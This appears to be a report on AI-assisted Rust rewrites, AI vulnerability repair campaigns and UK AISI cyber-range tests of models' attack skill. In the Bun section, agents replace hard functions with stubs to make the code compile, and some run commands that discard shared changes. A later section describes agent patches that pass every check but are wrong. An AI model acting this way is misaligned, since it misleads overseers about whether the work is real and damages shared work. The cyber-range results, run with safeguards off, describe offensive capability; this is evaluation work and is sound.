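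Google has published the library, giflib-rs, as an example for others, but many systems still use the C version. By June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* listed three releases of Debian Linux as vulnerable, although Debian's development versions had a repaired C library. Mind's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), updated in July, marks the flaw as exploitable in OpenWrt, which runs on many home routers, and in two older branches of Yocto, which manufacturers use to build Linux for their devices.

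### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language newer than C that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer and is not memory-safe. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code, its coding tool.

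Memory-safety bugs kept appearing in Bun even though its developers fuzzed it around the clock and tested every change with a tool that detects memory errors. For example, Bun could use freed memory if a program reset a compression stream while a write to it was still in progress. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a manual rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. AI agents did the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner's account is unusually detailed, but he works for Anthropic, which sells the model he used.

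The agents had to translate 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner wanted the Rust to look as much like the Zig as possible, and planned to make it more idiomatic later.

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then examined every field of every data structure to work out how long its data had to live.
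2. Agents translated three files as a trial, and then all 1,448. Two more agents reviewed each translation, with instructions only to look for faults, and another applied the corrections.
3. The agents worked through the compiler errors, which numbered about 16,000 after they had reorganised the code into separate packages.
4. They got simple commands to run, and then repaired failing tests until the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

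Up to 64 agents worked at once, and they sometimes interfered with each other's work. Early on, several ran commands that hid or discarded changes in the shared code, so Sumner banned those commands. When he told the agents to make everything compile, they replaced difficult functions with stubs. He then had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing their code by hand.

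The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It depended on the kind of test suite that few old programs have. Bun's tests make over a million checks. They ran unchanged on the Rust version because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. Sumner says the agents neither skipped nor deleted any tests.

The result has about 780,000 lines of Rust, about 4% of them in unsafe blocks. Most of those blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. The 4% understates how much of Bun remains outside Rust's protection, because it doesn't count the C and C++ code. About a fifth of Bun's own code is C++, and Bun also contains several large libraries in those languages, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

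#### What went wrong, and what improved

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. A simplified example is this line, which adds a file to a list and checks that it landed in the expected place:

```rust
debug_assert!(files.insert(new_file) == expected);
```

The equivalent line in Zig always adds the file, but Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside its brackets from the version that users receive. The line therefore worked while developers were testing but did nothing for users, and some users' pages stopped updating correctly during development.

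Another fault shows how Rust protects memory. The agents had left a placeholder value in the code that stores long file names, which cut its capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The smaller limit also exposed an old mistake, copied from the Zig code, that made the program write one place past the end of a list. The Rust version panicked when this happened, whereas the Zig version could have corrupted memory on Linux and macOS, where it ran without bounds checks.

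The new version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. Many were memory leaks, in which a program never releases memory it no longer needs. After 2,000 builds of a test project in one process, the old version used 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. The rewrite also made Bun 2% to 5% faster.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blames the old bugs on poor engineering at Bun, according to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026). He also asks why, if the tests are good enough to justify trusting a million lines of unreviewed Rust, they didn't catch the bugs in the Zig. Tests are good at detecting when a familiar feature breaks, while Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that appear only under rare timing or in unusual error cases. But Kelley is right that passing the tests doesn't show that the new code is correct, as the 19 faults confirm. Sumner says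 he read much of the code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, though nobody could have read all of it closely in 11 days.

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and its users hardly noticed the change. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, which was then available to others only as a test release. The cloud company Prisma has also built a service on the Rust version.

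Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls later made Fable, the model Sumner had used, temporarily unavailable. When AI controls meant to give defenders time also cut them off from the best models, defenders lose some of that time.

### What Microsoft did and didn't announce

Just before Christmas 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030". Headlines such as Thurrott's *Microsoft to Replace All C/C++ Code With Rust by 2030* presented his goal as a company plan, and people still cite it as one.

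Microsoft has no such plan. Hunt later clarified that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI and that his team's work was a research project. Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI* (2025) reports that Frank X. Shaw, the company's head of communications, also denied any plan to rewrite Windows 11 with AI. Hunt's original wording contributed to the misunderstanding, since he wrote of rewriting "Microsoft's largest codebases" and repeatedly used the word "our".

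The Stack's *Rewriting Windows in Rust* quotes the project's target as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Five months later, Sumner's agents averaged almost 49,000 lines a day on Bun, a rate that would produce a million lines in about three weeks. But Bun is one program with an excellent test suite, while Windows has to work with decades of other companies' software and hardware, much of which Microsoft can't test.

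### Two new versions of curl

Google and Bun's developers rewrote software for their own use, but the people who rewrote curl, a widely used data transfer program, had no connection with the project. The first Rust version, urlx, appeared a few months before November 2026, when a second was released under the name curl. The second version's creators put its cost at $8,600. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, counted 340,000 lines of Rust in it, compared with 185,000 lines of C in the original.

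He finds this fascinating but doesn't think it matters much. In his view, writing the code once was never the hard part. The agents had thorough documentation, thousands of tests and hundreds of open-source programs that show how people use curl. The models had also seen curl's code in training. He calls all this a perfect specification, which the rewriters didn't have to produce because curl's community had built it over decades.

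In the roughly three weeks the agents took, curl's developers merged more than 300 commits (recorded changes to the code), including fixes for a few vulnerabilities. The Rust version lacked these changes when it was finished. Stenberg also stresses that programs built against curl decades ago still work with it. A rewrite may prove equally stable, but users will need decades to find out.

He is right about why people will stay with curl. Depending on a copy with no known maintainers is a risk even if every line is safe Rust, and this copy also has 84% more code to maintain.

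His argument is weaker against rewriting in general. He acknowledges that the new projects could translate curl's changes as they arrive. Repeating the entire $8,600 translation every month would cost little more than $100,000 a year. Reviewing the results would be harder. IFP argues that human review now takes longer than translation. An automatic translator that followed curl's changes without review could pass mistakes on to every user.

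The problem of falling behind also disappears if the original developers do the rewriting. Bun's team stopped developing the Zig version, so the rewrite didn't have to keep up with it. curl's developers could do the same, but Stenberg prefers constant small improvements.

The balance may be different again for a neglected library. If nobody has changed the C code for five years, developers of a Rust version have no new improvements to copy over, and one new maintainer may be better than none. But such a library probably also lacks tests and documentation like curl's, so the translation would be harder to check.

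One of Stenberg's readers suggested these rewrites may be useful even if they never replace curl, because people are at least working on the problem. The reader may be right. Another Rust version, rsurl, comes with a library that C programs can call, which makes it easier to try.

### A smaller, faster tree-sitter

Tree-sitter is a C library that turns source code into a syntax tree, a structured description of the program's parts. Code editors and many other tools use it. The developer of ast-grep, a tool that searches code by structure, had wanted to improve tree-sitter for years but thought it was too much work for one person. After seeing Bun's rewrite and others, he had ChatGPT translate tree-sitter's core into Rust and used the existing tests to check that the Rust version behaved the same way.

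The goal of the rewrite was speed. The new core parses code 30% faster. Outlining a set of files with ast-grep takes 22% less processor time overall and produces exactly the same output, but uses 30% more memory.

Some of the gain in simplicity came from dropping features. Tree-sitter can reuse parts of the old syntax tree, which editors need in order to update the tree after each keystroke. The developer of ast-grep, which reads whole files, removed this ability. The Rust core still works with the existing tree-sitter grammars, which others wrote to describe each programming language, but this compatibility requires many raw pointers and unsafe blocks.

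This is a good example of what "rewritten in Rust" may leave out. The new core suits its creator, but an editor can't simply switch to it, and the remaining unsafe code makes the security benefit uncertain. Users who only want Rust's safety would have to check what the program still does and how much of its code the compiler protects.

### Rewriting everything or only the exposed parts

Programmers have long warned against rewriting working software from scratch. The work takes years, and users get few improvements in the meantime. Old code also contains fixes that nobody documented. A strange-looking line may prevent a crash on one printer or work around a bug in another company's product. A new programmer who doesn't know what the line is for may leave it out, bringing the problem back for customers.

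AI greatly weakens the complaint about time. Bun's developers could accept an 11-day interruption but not a year-long one. AI helps less with preserving the unwritten lessons. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions told ReversingLabs, a security company, that syntax is rarely the hard part of changing languages. A model has to preserve assumptions about memory ownership, what happens after an error and which operations can run at the same time, and it needs some source of information about which behaviour is correct.

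Copying the old program closely, as Sumner did, keeps many of these lessons because the agents translate the strange line along with the rest. But it also keeps old mistakes, such as the write past the end of Bun's list, and tends to leave more unsafe code. A more idiomatic redesign lets the compiler check more of the code, but it also gives the translator more chances to discard something important. Developers can reduce this conflict by translating closely first and improving the code later, as long as they actually return to improve it.

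Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* recommends gradual migration and rejects both complete rewrites and automatic translation into bad Rust. In practice, gradual migration usually means writing new code in Rust and replacing the old parts that attackers can reach most easily, especially parsers. Android took this course. Linux, Windows and Git have also kept their C and are adding Rust around it, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

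Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, is moving its image decoders to Rust one at a time, using a common structure its developers created (Antipov, 2026, *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых*). A decoder is relatively easy to replace because the rest of the browser mostly gives it a file and receives a picture.

Google has also added Rust to the modem firmware in its Pixel phones, which is mostly C and C++. The Rust code handles DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses, so it has to read messages from outside the phone. Google's *Bringing Rust to Pixel Baseband* (2026) reports that the engineers tested memory allocation and calls between the languages before building the DNS library. They also had to fit Rust's compiler into the firmware's existing build system, because a simpler method could have caused conflicts between Rust components later.

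Larger pieces of software can be translated in the same way. The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, translated the parts of its JavaScript engine that read a script and prepare it to run. They gave Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, hundreds of small requests. Willison quotes their requirement that the old and new versions produce byte-for-byte identical output. The work took about two weeks and produced 25,000 lines of Rust. A manual translation would have taken several months.

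Partial replacement creates more unsafe boundaries between Rust and C. Sumner decided against a gradual rewrite partly because temporary code tends to become permanent. His choice makes sense for Bun, whose parts share a lot of data. The boundary is much easier to get right for an image decoder with a small interface to the rest of a program.

The new parser also needs the same scrutiny as the old one. A report on Openwall (2026), a security site, describes an AI-assisted search of Rust projects that had confirmed 63 flaws by August, including two in Chromium's Rust image code. Some of the 63 were only panics. When developers replace only the exposed parts, a determined attacker can still look for logic errors in the new code and memory errors in the old code behind it.

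### Who maintains the new version and who uses it

| Rewrite | Who maintains it | Who has switched |
|---|---|---|
| giflib-rs | Google | Google's production systems |
| Bun | Bun's existing team at Anthropic | Claude Code and Prisma by July 2026 |
| Second Rust curl | Its creators, whose plans are unclear | No major user known |
| Tree-sitter core | ast-grep's developer | Built for ast-grep, unsuitable for most editors |

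Bun is in the strongest position because the people who knew the old program maintain the new one, and its users will switch when they install the next version. Google could switch its own systems without persuading anyone else, but that didn't make a router with the C version of giflib any safer. The people who rewrote curl would have to persuade users one by one to switch, while competing with the original project.

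A distributor can avoid much of that persuasion. Canonical is replacing Ubuntu's basic commands with Rust versions for all users, and extended this to `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.10. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for the Rust commands, none of them for memory bugs. When a distributor switches, an ordinary update can bring a rewrite's new bugs to millions of people.

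## Campaigns to find and repair flaws in existing code

Owners who keep their C and C++ code can use AI to look for flaws and repair them one at a time. A repair usually changes a few lines, so nobody has to show that an entire new program behaves like the old one. But finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had identified 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026, and maintainers had fixed 629.

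### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

A repair has seven steps, and AI can do at least part of most of them.

1. Find a possible flaw. A fuzzer does this by making the program fail, and a language model by reading the source code.
2. Reproduce it, usually with an input that triggers the fault every time. Some AI agents write a working exploit and run it in an isolated copy of the software.
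3. Judge how severe it is. This depends on what an attacker could do with the flaw and on whether outsiders can reach the faulty code at all.
4. Report it privately to the project's maintainers. By convention, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the maintainers are quicker.
5. Write a fix. An agent has to trace the failure back to its cause, because the line that crashes is often not the line that is wrong.
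6. Check the fix. The program must still compile and pass its tests, and the input from step 2 must no longer cause trouble. Some agents also fuzz the repaired program or ask a second model to review the change.
7. Release a new version. The maintainers decide when, and the fix protects only the users who install it.

Suppose a program receives messages that state their own length, and copies that many bytes:

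```c
char out[100];
memcpy(out, msg->data, msg->stated_length);
```

A fuzzer sends a message that claims to be 5,000 bytes long, and the program writes past the end of `out`. An agent repairs it by adding a check:

```c
if (msg->stated_length <= sizeof(out))
    memcpy(out, msg->data, msg->stated_length);
```

The agent's repair checks only the size of the destination. The fuzzer's message is now harmless and the tests pass, but if an attacker sends 10 bytes and claims to have sent 100, the program will still copy 90 bytes too many, as in Heartbleed. In safe Rust, every ordinary copy between slices would check the size of both the source and the destination. The C repair covers only one line, and the programmer may have made the same mistake on twenty others.

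Good repair work therefore includes looking for other instances of the same mistake. Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI, built a system that takes old CVEs, identifies the mistake behind each one and searches other code for it. This allows repairs to cover flaws that resemble known ones, but the search can miss some.

Developers can also make most buffer overflows unexploitable without rewriting C code in another language. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how Google's repair agent annotated parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. The annotations give the compiler the length of each block of memory, so it can insert bounds checks like Rust's. Attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by the owner. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that flaw and most other overflows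 in the annotated code unexploitable. Bounds checks don't stop use-after-free bugs, though, and they protect only annotated code.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Campaigns on real software can't show how many flaws the AI missed, because nobody knows how many there were. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting flaws. In the final round, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on C and Java software such as curl, Wireshark and systemd. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that models could not reproduce the answers from their training data.

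DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them. All 11 were in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and none of the six real flaws in C got a patch.

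Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per completed task, which could be a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, a verdict on somebody else's warning, or a set of these linked together. That figure is therefore too low for the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws they patched, planted and real. This is too high for a single system, because the seven teams often repaired the same flaws.

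Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the results with access to the teams' code and the organisers' records. They counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Many of the planted flaws were not very hard to find. A standard fuzzer, under laboratory conditions, found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, largely because its system kept running while those of its two closest rivals stopped partway through the week. Zhang and colleagues judged that a system that only applied basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

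That is fairly good news for defenders, because reliability is an ordinary engineering problem and the language models of 2025 were much weaker than today's. The results are less informative about flaws that only a very strong attacker would find, since the organisers had to think of each planted flaw themselves.

### Fixes that pass every check and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether automatic checks can tell a good patch from a bad one. They gave the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, to two simple agents: Claude Code and a small program built for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents produced 110 patches that compiled, stopped the failure and passed the project's tests. Two people then reviewed every patch and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%).

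Some of these patches treated the symptom and not the cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions. Others repaired the path that had crashed but not a second path to the same fault. A patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave some pictures the wrong colours along their edges. Another patch removed an instruction that freed memory, so the program leaked it instead. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, patches relied on the length stated in the packet itself, the same mistake as in the example above.

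The finalists mostly did better than these simple agents, but their accuracy varied widely. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 23% for the least accurate team that Zhang and colleagues list. Shellphish had no incorrect patches. Its system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes and discarded doubtful fixes, though Zhang and colleagues think the particular flaws it patched also helped.

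Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so these error rates are probably too high for current agents. The experiment's figures for spending and labor may stay accurate for longer. The two agents used about $340 of language model time, while the manual review took two person-weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the review took about 45 minutes per patch, about as long as the finalists' systems took to write one.

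### CodeMender and OpenAI's repair agent

CodeMender, the Google DeepMind agent that annotated libwebp, spends most of its effort diagnosing flaws and checking fixes. It can run the program in a debugger, fuzz it, compare its behaviour before and after a change, and use a solver to determine whether a condition in the code can ever be true. A second model compares the old and new code and flags changes that might break something. In one case a crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the agent traced the mistake to how the program tracked nested XML elements. Popa and Flynn reported that open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in its first six months, some in programs of up to 4.5 million lines. Human researchers reviewed all of them before submission.

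Google widened the use of CodeMender in July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a version for companies. It scans code, uses an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and proposes a tested fix for a developer to approve. Eight days later, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that CodeMender would also write patches for memory-safety flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service finds in C and C++ projects.

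Pairing a fuzzer with an AI agent makes sense because a fuzzer almost never raises a false alarm. It always has an input that makes the program fail, so the agent starts with a reproduced flaw. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more time to review than they were worth. CodeMender sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code, and Google's engineers read each patch first while the service is in its trial phase. Google didn't update the figure of 72 accepted fixes in its July announcements, so it isn't yet clear how many flaws the new arrangement is fixing.

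OpenAI released a private test version of its agent, Aardvark, in October 2025. It renamed the agent Codex Security on March 6, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. In the previous 30 days, the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). These counts don't measure how many flaws were repaired. OpenAI also said that during the trial, false positives had fallen by more than half and findings with overrated severity had fallen by more than 90%, as it-daily reports. Without the starting rates, those percentages don't show how many false alarms remain.

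The company has since put more emphasis on fixing flaws. On June 22, 2026, it announced a programme with Trail of Bits that sends security engineers, equipped with OpenAI's models, to help open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in an early round on 19 projects, the engineers identified hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted. One example from OpenAI's wider work is a use-after-free bug that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 23 years.

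Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that, in the public part of the work, the company's engineers had submitted 64 sets of changes, of which the projects had already accepted 37. The engineers had also filed 51 issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix. The 58% acceptance rate is high for such an early stage, since many of the other changes were still under review. But some of the 37 added tests or tools instead of repairing a flaw, and engineers had checked everything before a maintainer saw it because, as OpenAI says, its models still produce many false positives.

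*OpenAI Announces Pipeline to Find, Exploit and Patch Software Flaws*, published by EconoTimes on November 7, describes OpenAI's planned system for taking flaws from discovery to patch with less manual work.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's campaign is the largest with detailed public figures. Its Project Glasswing gave partners early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, separately from the partners' work on their own code.

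By May 22 the scan had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, including 1,094 that they agreed were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

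Anthropic gave several reasons why few flaws had been fixed. Many reports were recent, and the maintainers still had much of their 90 days left. The company may also have missed fixes that projects released without public notice. It acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

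The following table shows how the campaign developed, covering flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports, projects and fixes come from a snapshot that Coopersmith posted to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
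| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day, Anthropic and its partners sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers fixed about three flaws a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reported but unfixed flaws, even if no more reports arrived. The actual backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers will decide that some real flaws don't need fixing.

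The 90-day period explains less than it did in May, because by late August it had ended for every flaw reported by May 22. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of those flaws.

By November the security firms had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% as real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases at their request, and warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, so they read most of the reports they receive. The largest drop comes between reading a report and releasing a fix.

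About two-thirds of the CVEs that Anthropic had publicly listed by then involve reads or writes outside a block of memory, or use-after-free bugs. Microsoft and Google found a similar share in their own C and C++ code, although Anthropic chose which projects to scan and most of the published flaws have been fixed. Safe Rust would have prevented most of these memory bugs, but not the flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. That flaw was a missing check in the program's logic, so a faithful translation into Rust would have copied it. Repair campaigns can remove such flaws, which gives them an advantage over rewriting.

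### The dispute over the figures

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings. Each entry begins as a digital fingerprint of the report, which doesn't reveal the flaw but lets outsiders confirm later that Anthropic hasn't altered the report. In September 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in showing that other people's data are unreliable.

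The ledger contained 2,736 of the 26,153 findings. It listed 245 as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed, less than half of the 421 on the dashboard. Garrity calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the models' findings. That percentage is correct but is a poor measure of how maintainers responded, because most of the findings had never reached them. They had fixed about 9% of the reports that the ledger listed as sent and still active.

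Garrity also asked how Anthropic could claim that more than 91% of the examined findings were real when the ledger had more withdrawals than fixes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly answers this. The company may withdraw an entry because the flaw was already known, or because an edit to the report changed its fingerprint. Its figure for real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so a finding can count as real without being useful to the people who receive it. The curl project had this experience when five findings from Mythos turned out to be three false alarms, one harmless bug and one vulnerability.

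The two counts of fixes differed by more than 200, which these definitions don't explain. The ledger may have been out of date when Garrity examined it, since it had received only two bulk updates by then and had grown to 7,349 entries by November. In November Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent, after finding that many of its reports duplicated each other. Some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

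The disagreement about severity matters more for repair. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software, but in May the outside firms had also confirmed only 62% of the examined Mythos Preview candidates as serious. A maintainer with fifty reports needs to know which to fix first, and ratings that put nearly all of them in the top two categories don't help much.

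### Firefox and companies that own their code

Repairs went much faster when the people who received the findings were paid to act on them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning and repair tool based on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, about 100 a day.

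Anthropic attributes the difference to ownership. A company repairs its own code, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and has to go through private disclosure. That is plausible, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the companies found, how serious they were or how many companies took part. Mozilla's 271 is also a count of fixed flaws, so it doesn't show what share of the reports led to a repair.

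Firefox also shows why one round of repairs isn't enough. Mozilla had already looked for flaws in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two versions later, a stronger model found 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as the earlier model had found, and many of them had presumably been there all along.

Even so, a single repair can stop several attackers. OpenAI's researchers found a flaw in how Firefox runs WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages. Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into software. By OpenAI's account, the fix led five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. If that is right, several skilled attackers had been relying on the same flaw. Nobody broke into Firefox at the contest.

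### How far people are the bottleneck

Anthropic says independent human review limits how fast it can disclose flaws. The evidence supports this for open-source software. The systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes to write a patch, whereas a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to fix. Open-source projects also have few maintainers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers were responsible for over 90% of the code added in a year.

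But companies that sell AI models have an obvious reason to blame delays on people, and the models cause part of the delay. If the models' reports, severity ratings and patches were always correct, maintainers could accept most reports after a quick look. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a large share of the patches that passed every test were wrong, so skipping the review is risky. Maintainers also have to consider more than correctness, such as whether a fix will break some user's unusual setup.

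Money can reduce the shortage of people. Trail of Bits got 37 changes accepted on 19 projects in an initial effort that, according to SiliconANGLE, began with a five-day sprint. Maintainers across hundreds of projects fixed Anthropic's findings at three a day in total. The Trail of Bits changes were not all security fixes, and its engineers may have started with the easy ones. Still, offering a tested patch and someone to discuss it seems to work better than sending a report. It also takes up the time of scarce experts, since Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research group to the task.

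The most dangerous flaws can take months to fix, even with plenty of help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 21, 2026, describes two months of work on two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of websites. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while security companies prepared protections for when the flaws became public. One security company, Calif, had found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another, Wiz, found both independently.

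A backlog of unreported flaws is dangerous because attackers may find the same flaws and would have no reason to tell the maintainers. VulnCheck warned in June that other researchers would find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before the company reported them, and that attackers might too. In the September audit, Garrity counted 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic's report arrived.

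## Tests and incidents that show the pace of AI attack

The danger from a backlog of unrepaired flaws depends on how skilled attackers are, and AI models' skill at attacking grew very quickly in tests during 2026. In April, the best model took over a small, weakly defended test network in three of ten attempts. In November, another model took over a much better protected network in all 12 attempts. Attacks on real organisations have also increased, but so far they mostly use old weaknesses and familiar tools.

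### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems practise attacks. The tester gives an AI agent a goal, such as taking control of the whole network, and the agent must plan and carry out the attack by itself. Capture-the-flag challenges are narrower, because each is a single puzzle, such as breaking into one program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On a range, a model that is good at each step may still fail because it loses track of the plan.

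The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted weaknesses that together give it a complete route to the goal.

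Real companies often have software that looks for suspicious activity and staff who respond to it, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password. AISI's early ranges had neither, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model could therefore do well on them after a hundred clumsy attempts, even though a good security team might have thrown it out after three.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

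Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts by May.

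AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI planted no route through it. The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

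| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

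GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI noticed that both models did original research by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can reliably take over this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But every run attacked the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence about how many other networks the model could take over.

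The test conditions also favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the result doesn't show that any customer could do the same with the public version. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

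Because of the setup mistake, the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. Agents also start inside the network in The Last Ones, so the two tests are still comparable in this respect. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a security team might well notice 15 hours of experiments. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and a model that succeeds every time may be capable of more.

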